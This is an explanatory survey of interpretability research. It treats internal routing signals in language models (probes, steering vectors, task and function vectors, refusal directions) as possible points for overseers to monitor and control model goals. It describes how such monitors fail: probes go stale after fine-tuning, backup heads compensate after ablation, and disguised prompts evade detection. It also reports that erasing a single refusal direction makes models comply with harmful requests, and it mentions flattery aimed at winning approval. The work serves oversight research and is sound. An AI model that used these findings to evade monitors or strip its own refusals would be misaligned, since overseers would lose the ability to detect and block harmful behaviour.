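# Internal routing in neural networks as a point for monitoring and controlling model goals

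## What is internal routing, and why might it be a place for oversight?

Internal routing is the process by which part of a neural network's internal state determines which later computations run. A large language model translates, writes code, refuses requests and plays fictional characters with one fixed set of weights, so the numbers it computes from the prompt must determine which of these it does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, have looked for compact signals in those numbers that determine the model's behavior. If such signals exist and are reliable, developers, auditors and other overseers could monitor them to learn what a model has started to do, and could block a harmful course of action before it reaches the output. A control point is a place in the network where overseers can read a signal or intervene.

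### Looking inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream, a running vector at each token position, as a shared channel that the layers read from and write to. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between token positions, and a feed-forward block then processes each position on its own. Both parts add their results to the stream, so at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have written. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

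The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It is a natural place to look for a switch because a component can write a signal into a few of these dimensions, where it stays for any later layer to read unless some component deletes it.

Four tools do most of the looking. All of them work on activations, the values inside the network during a particular run.

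A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. For example, Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on the residual stream at the last token of a prompt to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Such a probe only compares a weighted sum of activations with a threshold, and it changes nothing in the model.

Steering changes a model's activations by adding a vector to them while the model runs. One common method is to average the activations over prompts of one kind, subtract the average over prompts of another kind, and add a multiple of the difference. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) uses this method among others.

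Ablation removes a component or a direction, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value, to see what depends on it.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with three runs. In the first two, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. In the third, the model gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards Paris, that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. What the experiment can find depends on the choice of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model represents the language, while patching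 from a sentence about the Louvre would locate where it represents the landmark.

### Routing, and an example small enough to check by hand

The usual way to write routing down is

$$y = \sum_i g_i(x)\, f_i(x)$$

where the $f_i$ are the computations the network could perform on an input $x$, and the gates $g_i$ choose among them. If one gate is 1 and the rest are 0, the network performs exactly one computation. Intermediate values give a blend. Some networks contain this equation by construction: in the mixture-of-experts design of *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), a gate of zero means that the network skips that sub-network altogether.

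Most networks have no labelled gates, but under a broad enough definition, routing happens throughout them. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) counts ordinary attention as routing, since each head computes weights from the content of the tokens and uses them to select among the available vectors. Even a single ReLU neuron, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, is a gate multiplied by a linear function. A definition that covers every neuron is of little use to an overseer. A narrower and more interesting case is a routing representation, an internal state that sets many gates at once and is distinct from the content those gates act on. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) makes this distinction between "instruction" and "state", and observes that the residual stream carries both.

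*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) gives a simple example. The input is a pair of numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The right answer is the first number in context A and the second in context B, and the two contexts are equally common.

A linear network with a single path that is always open learns the weights that minimize its average squared error. The first number has an average square of 1/3. Its average product with the right answer is 1/6, because it is the answer half the time and unrelated to the answer the other half. The best weight is the second value divided by the first, or 1/2, and the same reasoning gives the second number a weight of 1/2. The network therefore returns the average of its inputs. For (1, −1) it returns 0, but the right answer is 1 in context A and −1 in context B.

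If the network has two paths, and a gate opens the first only in context A and the second only in context B, each path learns from one context alone. Training takes their weights to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the network is always right.

Adding the context as one more term would not let the ungated network solve the problem. In context A, the correct answers for the inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are 1 and −1. The single path gives 0 for both, and an added context term shifts both outputs by the same amount, so they stay equal. The context has to change what the network does with the two numbers, as it does through a gate.

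The example also shows what an overseer would gain from reading the gate. Both rules give 0.5 for the input (0.5, 0.5), so the answer doesn't show which rule the network is using. The gate does, so the overseer can also predict the network's answer to (1, −1), an input nobody has tried yet.

Saxe and colleagues supply the gates by hand, as part of the data, but an ordinary network would have to learn its own. That looks possible in small cases. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (2024) shows that a two-layer network can represent such gates, and *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) derives that a ReLU network's gates must follow the context on one context-dependent task.

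### Why watch the switch, and why that might fail

A switch acts before the output, so an overseer who can read it has some warning. Informative signals can certainly appear early. When Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a small open model with 26 layers, about real places and invented ones such as "Norlandia", a probe could separate the two perfectly from layer 5 onwards. (Whether that signal is a switch is another matter, and the answer turns out to be mostly no.)

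There is also some reason to hope that a switch has few dimensions. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

The largest potential gain is in coverage. In the two-number example, a single gate determines the network's response to every possible input. If a harmful persona worked the same way, one reading of the gate would cover everything the persona might write, including things no evaluator had thought to test, whereas a text filter has to judge each output separately. Duan also notes that a probe takes less compute to run than a second model acting as a guard, and adds little delay.

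The same evidence can support a less hopeful view. If two neurons carry 55% of a verdict, the other 45% lies elsewhere, and a switch could be spread much more thinly. Ye and colleagues can separate instruction from content exactly in mixture-of-experts models because the router reads the residual stream through a known matrix. An ordinary ("dense") transformer has no such matrix, and instruction and content are mixed in the same vector.

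A switch may also move when a model is updated. Duan trained probes on two small open models, then kept the probes fixed while altering the models in ways that companies routinely do. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, sharply reduced probe accuracy in roughly 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, did so in 43% to 54%. ("Sharply" here means by at least 0.05 in AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) Probes for private information went stale in 57% of cases, but probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe went stale in only 8%. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the signal had usually survived but changed direction. In a targeted set of cases, Duan also repaired stale probes without new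 labels by realigning the activations. Movement therefore looks more like a maintenance problem than a fatal one, at least for ordinary updates that aren't designed to defeat a monitor.

Finally, the switch may be only one of several routes to the same behaviour. GPT-2 small, an early and well-studied language model, completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three lowers the model's margin in favour of the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. An overseer who removed only those three heads would therefore have left the behaviour mostly intact.

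### Four tests for a control point

These possibilities are easy to confuse because a striking experiment tends to suggest more than it establishes. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the experiments had established. In their running example, if a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may not cause it. If changing the activations changes refusal, then they affect it under the conditions tested, but they may not be the only mechanism, and the effect may not hold against a new attack. Four questions help to keep these inferences apart.

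1. Can overseers read the signal on new kinds of input?
2. Does changing the signal change behaviour?
3. Does the signal select a computation, or only favour an answer?
4. Does the behaviour depend on the signal, or can another path replace it?

To pass the reading test, a probe must work on prompts in new phrasings and languages, under deliberate attack, and, given Duan's results, on later versions of the same model. A high score on held-out examples from the same collection is not enough, because a probe can rely on anything that happens to accompany the label, such as the phrasing or length of the harmful prompts.

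Being able to detect something with a direction in a model's activations gives little assurance that the same direction can be used to control it. Galeone and colleagues took a direction that separated invented places from real ones without error and added it to the model's activations. The model refused less often and made up more answers. The direction that did produce refusals was almost at a right angle to both of the detection directions they had built. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result, in small evaluations, for a probe that predicted whether an answer would be correct. Seven ways of choosing a steering direction all changed the outputs, but none changed them as intended. Steering tests also need a comparison with random vectors of the same size, since a large enough push in any direction will disturb a model.

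A researcher can test whether an intervention switches the network to another computation or only biases its output by checking whether the effect varies from input to input as the other computation would require. In the two-number example, flipping the gate from A to B changes the answer for (1, −1) from 1 to −1, changes the answer for (−1, 1) from −1 to 1, and leaves the answer for (0.5, 0.5) unchanged. Adding a constant to the output shifts all three answers by the same amount.

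Steering experiments often don't show whether an intervention changed which computations run or only shifted the output scores. One of the most successful results in Galeone and colleagues' paper is an example. Their model normally wrapped data in a code block, starting with a row of backticks, where the user wanted a bare opening brace. They took the output vector for the brace, subtracted the one for the backticks, and added the result in the last six layers. The code blocks disappeared on every query, and none of 100 random directions had any effect. This is excellent control, but the vector encodes only a preference for one token over another, so it may simply change the first token, after which the rest of the answer follows in the ordinary way. Adding a vector can have either effect, depending on the layer. At an early layer, it can push many later neurons across their thresholds and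 so change which computations run, while the same vector at the last layer can only shift the scores.

The test of dependence is the hardest to run, because the two obvious experiments, patching and ablation, can give conflicting results. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching measures how much a component differs between two inputs, while ablation measures how much it contributes on one of them. Suppose a model adds the contributions of two components and answers "yes" if the sum is positive. On one input each contributes 3, and on another each contributes −1, for a total of −2 and the answer "no". Patching either component, by copying its value from the first input into the second, makes the sum 3 − 1 = 2 and changes the answer to "yes". Ablating either one, by deleting its contribution on the second input, makes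 the sum −1, so the answer is still "no". We would conclude from patching that each component controls the decision, but from ablation that neither matters.

Heimersheim and Nanda discuss components in an OR arrangement, where either one is enough to produce the behaviour. Restoring one of them in a damaged run brings the behaviour back, but damaging one of them in an intact run has no effect. They recommend choosing the direction of the experiment with this in mind. Joshi and colleagues argue that even a patch that breaks the behaviour does not prove that the component was necessary on a particular input without a further model of what stays fixed.

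Researchers also disagree about what happens inside a network that seems to repair itself after an ablation. Gong and colleagues hold that the backup heads in GPT-2 small are dormant until the main heads are removed, and they prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues think no dormant components are activated. They weakened a signal gradually instead of deleting it, and found that most of the downstream components they examined responded roughly linearly. Many of these components had been counteracting the signal all along, and they stop doing so when it is deleted. They found the same pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 small circuit.

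In one experiment, Gong and colleagues froze the backup heads at their normal outputs and then removed the main ones, and performance fell sharply. This result fits both accounts, because freezing would stop dormant backups from activating and would also stop heads that normally oppose the main ones from reducing their opposition. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, overseers could partly predict from the weights alone, before any ablation, which components would compensate. But if some backups are truly dormant, overseers would have to remove the main path first and then search again.

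Monitoring and blocking require different results from these tests. A monitor can use a signal that has no influence on the behaviour, as long as the signal reliably accompanies it, but the monitor will miss cases where the model produces the behaviour by a route that lacks the signal. A block has to change the behaviour and close the other routes to it. Without evidence of selection, there is little reason to expect the broad coverage that made a switch attractive.

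### Tasks, modes and goals

Finding a switch inside a model does not show whether it controls a task, a mode or a goal. A task is the job a prompt sets, such as naming the capital of a country. A mode is a persistent way of responding that can run across many tasks, such as refusing, playing a persona or behaving as if under test. A goal is narrower than a mode and is an outcome or preference that organises a model's choices across situations.

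Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, name two properties that most accounts attribute to goals. Goals direct behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve them, and they combine with new knowledge. Psychologists use the second property to tell a goal from a habit. They train a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. If the rat needs very little retraining to stop going to the old place, that counts as evidence of a goal. If it keeps going there, a habit is the better explanation.

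The same reasoning applies to a language model. Suppose a probe detects an internal state that precedes flattery. If the model keeps flattering a user who has made clear that flattery will lose their approval, the state looks like a mode. If the model drops the flattery and finds another way to win approval, a goal is the better guess. The flattery probe would then stop detecting anything while the model was still seeking approval, which is when an overseer would most need it.

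Evidence about one of the three is therefore not necessarily evidence about the others, and goals are the hardest to identify. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that no established method exists for attributing goals to AI agents. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, walk through small mazes to a marked square. In some mazes they left a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The model might have had some preference for keys or followed an association between keys and mazes, and its moves alone can't show which. Probes on the model's activations recovered a rough map that included the positions of the model and the marked square. But the prompt had assigned that square as the destination, and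 its position is content that a plan works on. Finding it with a probe reveals part of the task, but gives no direct evidence of what the same model would pursue under other instructions.

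## Do task vectors select a computation or push the output?

Tasks are easier to study than modes or goals because an experimenter can set a task exactly. Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a large language model will usually answer "Yellow", although nothing in the prompt names the task. This is in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task from examples without any change to its weights. In 2023, two groups independently found that a single vector inside the network can replace the examples. The vector could be a routing representation, or it could only make certain answers more likely.

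### How to extract a task from a prompt

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the network works in two stages. The early layers compress the examples $S$ into a task vector $\theta(S)$, and the later layers apply it to the query $x$:

$$\text{answer} = f\big(x;\ \theta(S)\big)$$

An ordinary run mixes these stages, so they used two runs to separate them. They first gave the model the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and saved the residual stream at the final arrow after a middle layer. Because the real query wasn't in this prompt, the saved vector couldn't contain any information about it. They then gave the model only the real query, "Corn →", overwrote the residual stream at the arrow with the saved vector, and let the remaining layers run. Since this prompt had no examples, any information about which task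 to do had to come from the vector.

Across 18 simple tasks and seven open models, this procedure kept roughly 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples. With neither examples nor vector, the figure was 10% to 20%. LLaMA 13B, for instance, named the capital of a country 17% of the time from the query alone, 84% with the vector and 86% with examples. Other tasks transferred less well. When the task was to name the previous letter of the alphabet, the model was right 5% of the time from the query alone, 34% with the vector and 50% with examples.

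The vector could also override contrary examples in the prompt. When the examples changed verbs from present to past tense but Hendel and colleagues inserted the vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of conflicting tasks, the model performed the inserted vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, started from the attention heads that carry the task. For each head, they averaged its output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrate a task. They then ran the model on spoiled prompts, which contain the same words with the answers shuffled, and replaced one head's output with its average from the good prompts. The rise in the probability of the right answer measures that head's causal effect. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they kept the ten with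 the largest effects across all tasks. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of the average outputs of those heads:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the chosen set of heads and $\bar{a}_h^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $h$ on task $t$. Todd and colleagues added $v_t$ to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network. Averaged over six tasks, accuracy on bare queries rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary prose. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

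### More than a push towards certain words

The simplest kind of push raises the scores of particular words, as the brace vector of Galeone and colleagues may do. This can't explain a vector that leads to Paris for France and Tokyo for Japan, but a general push towards capital cities might. The word "France" probably makes Paris, French and Europe all more likely, and the push would then be enough to put Paris first.

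Todd and colleagues converted each function vector directly into scores for words. For several tasks, the top words belonged to the right class, such as Moscow, Bangkok and Paris for the capitals vector. The researchers then built a substitute for each vector that matched the original only on its 100 highest-scoring words. For capitals, the substitute reached 58.1% accuracy, against 83.2% for the original, so a push towards a class of words may account for much of that effect. The substitute reached only 4.8% for antonyms, against 48.2%, and 5.7% for capitalising a word, against 70.5%, so those vectors must carry something else.

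A second reason to doubt that function vectors only push the output is that their effect collapses when they are added in late layers. A vector that only raised the scores of certain words should work at least as well there as in the middle of the network. Todd and colleagues infer that function vectors trigger nonlinear computations in the layers that follow.

Some vectors also combine in a way that suggests they act as separate instructions. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "give the capital of the first country in the list", added the one for "copy the last item", and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The resulting vector made GPT-J name the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when the model had ten examples of that task. But the same arithmetic for giving the opposite of the last word worked only 7% of the time, so task vectors are far from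 combining this way in general.

Neither of the 2023 papers explains how the later layers use the vector. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted task vector works like a single example, blended from all the examples in the original prompt. They derive this for simplified transformers with linear attention. Such a network multiplies the query by a matrix $W$ that it builds from the examples. If it has just one blended example, with input $\bar{x}$ and output $\bar{y}$, the matrix is, up to a constant,

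$$W = \bar{y}\,\bar{x}^{\top}$$

On this account, the vector selects a computation because it determines the matrix $W$, but the choice is narrow because every output of $W$ is a multiple of $\bar{y}$. If $W$ turns $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$, then both are multiples of $\bar{y}$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ twice must return $x$, so $c^2 = 1$. The only possible two-way mappings are therefore $y = x$ and $y = -x$.

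This predicts that task vectors will fail on tasks that run in both directions, and in Llama-7B they mostly did. One vector turned lower-case letters into capitals 91% of the time, and another did the reverse 99% of the time. When the task was to switch each letter to the opposite case, putting examples in the prompt gave 100% accuracy, while using a vector gave 55%. The exceptions were copying a letter, at 98%, and antonyms, at 73%, which Dong and colleagues match to $y = x$ and $y = -x$. The antonym match is only suggestive, since a language model doesn't necessarily represent "sad" as the negative of "happy".

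### Where and when a task representation appears

An overseer would like to read the task at any point in a prompt. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that this is often possible. They trained probes on Gemma 3 models of three sizes to identify which of 14 simple tasks a prompt demonstrated. Once the prompt contained a full example, the probes identified the task almost perfectly at every formatting token tested. Accuracy stayed high among tasks that share a vocabulary, so the probes weren't relying only on the words.

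To test whether the activations could make the model perform the task, Li and colleagues copied them from different tokens into bare prompts, as Hendel and colleagues had done with the arrow. In most tasks this worked only from the colon immediately before an answer. On two tasks that involved counting the colours or fruits in a short list, copying from the colon recovered less than half of the normal accuracy, even after 32 examples. When a prompt called for several different subtasks in a row, the vector at the colon covered only the first, and representations of the others formed at the commas before their answers. They conclude that steering "should not assume a stable, continuous task state". An intervention may therefore have to act at the right token, even though a monitor can read the current task at many.

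The representation also depends on how the user presents the task. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the function-vector method from examples to written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". The new vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, but the heads that carried them were mostly different from those used for examples. The 20 most important heads for instructions and the 20 most important for examples had seven in common in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Two random sets of 20 from the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would share 0.4 on average, so the overlap is small but larger than chance would predict.

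Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, though in some models adding one of them twice did about as well. Davidson and colleagues can't rule out a common representation that their method misses. Still, a monitor built from example prompts could fail when the same task is presented in another form, and Davidson and colleagues expect prompts that deliberately disguise the task to be especially hard to catch.

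A model can also start to answer without having settled on one task. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3 70B a series of sums with answers randomly given in numerals, English, French or Spanish, followed by "91 + 83 →". The model divided nearly all of its probability among the four correct answers, with shares of 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11. In the routing equation, this corresponds to several gates being partly open.

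In the smaller Llama-3 8B, the task vectors from mixed prompts lay between those of the pure tasks, at positions that reflected the mixture. Inserting a weighted average of two pure-task vectors also made both answers likely, but it produced more irrelevant output than a mixed prompt does, so blended vectors don't fully explain the behaviour. After the first token, the model tends to converge on a single task. A monitor that gives each prompt one task label could therefore miss a second, lower-weighted task that is present when the answer begins.

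Some networks learn tasks from examples without forming a clear task vector. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch to do linear regression from examples. With one prompt format, they could extract a vector that gave an average squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing. With the format of Hendel and colleagues, which has a separate arrow token, they found no sign of a task vector. Even with the first format, the vectors were often weak, and in deeper networks the information seemed to spread over several layers. Adding a term to the training loss could strengthen the vector and determine where it formed.

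### An edit that the model computes from

None of these experiments settles whether an edit changes what the later layers compute or only pushes the output toward a particular result, because nobody knows exactly what those layers should do with an internal state such as "translate into Spanish". Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, built a task where this is known. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves through eight states and write down the state after each move.

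In one version of the task, the states are the elements of the quaternion group, ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k. Each move multiplies the current state on the left by i, j, −i or −j. The rules include ij = k, jk = i and ki = j, and swapping the order of two different letters changes the sign. Starting from 1, the move j followed by i gives ij = k, while i followed by j gives ji = −k. A model can therefore work out the letter from a tally of the moves, but it has to follow their order to get the sign.

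Shih and colleagues looked for where the model stores the sign. They averaged the layer-12 residual stream separately for each sign, at the token where the model had just written it. The differences gave them a 16-dimensional subspace, which they call a register. They then shifted the register from its average for one sign to its average for the other without changing the written text, so the text could still show k while the register held −k.

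If the next move is i, the correct next state is ik = −j from k and j from −k. The model gave the sign that follows from the edited state 80% of the time, and 91% of the time in a second version of the task based on the symmetries of a square. With control edits of the same rank, in random directions or outside the register, the rate was only about 2%, because the model continued from the original state.

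A push towards a plus sign would also turn −j into j, so Shih and colleagues added a move-swap control, in which they kept the edited state and changed the next move. If the register holds −k and the move is j instead of i, the correct next state is j(−k) = −i, so a fixed push towards plus would give the wrong sign. The model's answers changed with the move. It gave the sign required by the actual move a higher probability than the sign required by the alternative move, by 0.57 in the quaternion task and 0.68 in the other. The edit therefore passes the same selection test as the gate in the two-number example.

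The edit could also have carried a ready-made next answer along with the state. To check, Shih and colleagues pasted in activations from real runs where the edited state had led to the opposite next sign. The model followed the current move in 80% of the quaternion trials and 90% of the others. The basic result also held in Mistral-7B, at 93% and 94%.

The result was weaker when the model wrote its own record of states instead of receiving a correct one. In the square task, the next sign still followed the edit 90% of the time, and the final answer did so 85% of the time. In the quaternion task, the next sign followed the edit 66% of the time, below the 70% pass mark the researchers had set in advance. These figures cover only runs in which the model's own record was correct up to the edit, which were under half of the runs in the quaternion task.

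The register was even smaller than 16 dimensions. One direction out of the 3,584 in the residual stream was enough in the quaternion task, and two were enough in the square task. Later layers sometimes read the register through several attention links. In the quaternion task, blocking a single link in layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect. In the square task, blocking any single link removed at most about a quarter of the effect, and blocking four together removed 69%. An overseer might therefore find a compact value to read or overwrite but be unable to block its effect by cutting a single connection.

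### Do function vectors restore the model's own state?

Shih and colleagues then steered the quaternion model with a function vector built from its own attention heads. This produced the target next state on 64% of new examples, but the internal change was very different from the register edit. The function vector was about twice as large as that edit, and no more than 13% of its energy lay inside the register. It might still have affected the register indirectly, through later layers.

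The next question was whether function vectors recreate the state a model reaches naturally in ordinary word tasks. If adding the vector switches a task on, the resulting state should resemble the one that good examples produce. Copying that natural state into the network should then also switch the task on, and so should adding a version of the vector no larger than the change the examples cause.

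They chose two settings in which steering was effective: changing verbs from present to past in Qwen2.5-7B, and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 64 new queries, they prepared a good prompt with ten correct examples and a spoiled prompt with the answers shuffled. Every intervention started from the spoiled prompt and changed activations only at the last token. As a reference, they replaced that token's activation with the one from the good prompt after the chosen layer and every later layer. This made the right answer more probable than an alternative on all 64 queries in both models. It typically multiplied the ratio of the right answer's probability to the alternative's by about 80 in Qwen and 14 in Llama.

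The table gives the effects that Shih and colleagues measured, as a share of the reference gain on a logarithmic scale.

| Change to the spoiled prompt | Qwen, present to past | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation at all remaining layers | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Natural activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
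| Another task's vector, same size as the full one | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same size as the full one | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Copying the natural activation at one layer and using the function vector at natural size both had almost no effect. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Successful steering therefore doesn't prove that researchers have found a switch. A change of that size can move the network far from any state it would reach by itself, and it may then give the right answer for reasons unrelated to how it normally recognises the task. An overseer who watched for the same direction in normal use might see very little of it.

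In Qwen, a function vector for a different task did at least as well as the past-tense one, so the effect can't come from selecting the past-tense task. Perhaps any large, structured change weakens the influence of the misleading examples, so the output depends more on the query's own associations. In Llama, only the English-to-Spanish vector clearly helped, so its effect was specific, but the vector still failed both tests of a natural state.

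Two further experiments looked at what happens after the vector is added. In the first, Shih and colleagues added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the network had quickly converted the vector into a lasting task state, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases tested across both models, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. This is weaker evidence against a switch than it may appear, because a signal that many layers read directly from the residual stream would also stop working once it was removed.

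In the second experiment, the prompt assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, and the researchers swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment 93% of the time and Llama 70%. The vectors' effect did not reverse with the swap, and part of it stayed with the same label. In Qwen, that part was more than three times as large as the part that depended on the assignment. This looks much more like a push on the output than a change of task.

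These networks may still contain a real task switch elsewhere. Shih and colleagues tested one task and one early layer in each model, layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama. They built the vectors from attention heads that are all in later layers. In a normal run, those heads would not yet have written their contribution at the layer where the experimenters copied the natural activation, so we would expect the copy to contain little of use.

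The original task vectors of Hendel and colleagues support the same conclusion. Each was a natural activation copied once at a single layer, and it worked even when the prompt contained examples of a conflicting task. Dong and colleagues found that layer 13 was the best place for such a copy in Llama-7B. The simplest explanation for all these findings is that a task representation forms in the middle layers and that the copies at layers 7 and 8 came too early. Trying the one-layer copy at each layer in turn would test this. If it worked in the middle layers, the function vectors of Shih and colleagues would look like a forceful substitute for a switch that the network sets in a later layer.

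### Signals that can be read but do not steer

The state-tracking models also give an unusually clear example of a signal that can be read but does not control behaviour. Shih and colleagues compared the model that had learned to write every intermediate state with the original model and with one trained only on final answers. In all three, a probe could read the current sign perfectly at the edited token, because that token was the sign. Editing the register redirected the next step only in the model trained on intermediate states, and results in the other two stayed at chance. Even in the model where editing worked, the choice of direction mattered. In the square task, editing the leading direction found from the average differences between signs worked only when they also edited a second direction.

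Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, report a less artificial example from research on gambling. People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of shares they hold, than after one they have settled by closing the account. Walsh and Barkett compared activations in Gemma 3 4B on 756 matched pairs of stories, each with one open and one settled outcome. The average difference at layer 18 gave a direction that separated the two kinds of story on new prompts, including some written by another model.

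They then added multiples of this direction while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The median change in both choices was zero at every strength they tried. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they pushed towards "settled" or towards "open", though pushing opposite ways should have opposite effects if the direction controls risk. A larger gap between two matched stories along the direction also did not predict a larger gap between the wagers.

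This null result is limited partly because steering often disturbed the format of the answers, so only about three quarters of the prompts gave usable comparisons. A flawed side test also suggests that the model may not have been using the distinction. When Walsh and Barkett asked it to label each story as open or settled, it was right only 52% of the time, although its activations separated the stories well. Steering towards "settled" raised its use of that label only from 14% to 20%. The direction may reflect a difference in wording that has little influence on any decision. If so, steering along it would not reveal how the model handles risk.

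A single direction can have a broad effect on output language. GPT-J completes "The word 'daily' means" with "every day", but with the English-to-French function vector of Todd and colleagues, it wrote "tous les jours". On another prompt, it continued in French for the rest of the sentence, although the examples used to build the vector had only translated single words. This is closer to switching the model into French than to favouring a particular answer.

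The effect varied between models, however. In GPT-NeoX and Llama 2 70B, the corresponding vectors raised accuracy well above the level without them, but it remained low. Some of the failures may have been poor translations in the right language, since the score required the correct French word. An overseer who wanted to rely on such a direction would have to test it in each model and score the language of the output as well as the accuracy of the translation.

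## How does a recognised request lead to refusal or another response policy?

Researchers have studied refusal closely, and in 2024 a single direction in a model's residual stream seemed to control it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the residual stream's average over harmless instructions from its average over harmful ones. When they erased the resulting direction from the residual stream, models that normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to comply. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B said it could not describe the benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous.

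This is strong evidence that the direction influences refusal, but refusal did not depend on it entirely. With their default system prompts in place, the edited Llama 2 models complied with only 4% to 23% of 159 harmful requests, compared with 78% to 84% for the edited Qwen models. Something else in Llama 2 must have supported refusal, and Arditi and colleagues could not explain the difference by the wording of the system prompts alone.

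Later work also suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds, for lack of capability and because a request is too vague. Different kinds have distinct directions, but steering along any of them gives much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Some components of refusal also remain after ablation. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a direction common to refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals on safety grounds. Different reasons for refusing may therefore converge on a shared path towards the output. The attention heads most closely associated with the common direction are in the late layers of a Llama and a Qwen model, but are spread across the early,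 middle and late layers of a Gemma model.

### Harmfulness and refusal

The direction that Arditi and colleagues found could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two, because the harmful requests in their data were also the ones that the models refused. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated harm from refusal by examining harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

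Zhao and colleagues read the residual stream at two positions. When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the last token of the user's instruction resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting tokens after the instruction, they resembled those for other accepted requests. The first position therefore mostly reflected what the user had asked for, and the second mostly what the model was about to do. The directions for harmfulness and refusal were also nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine of about 0.1.

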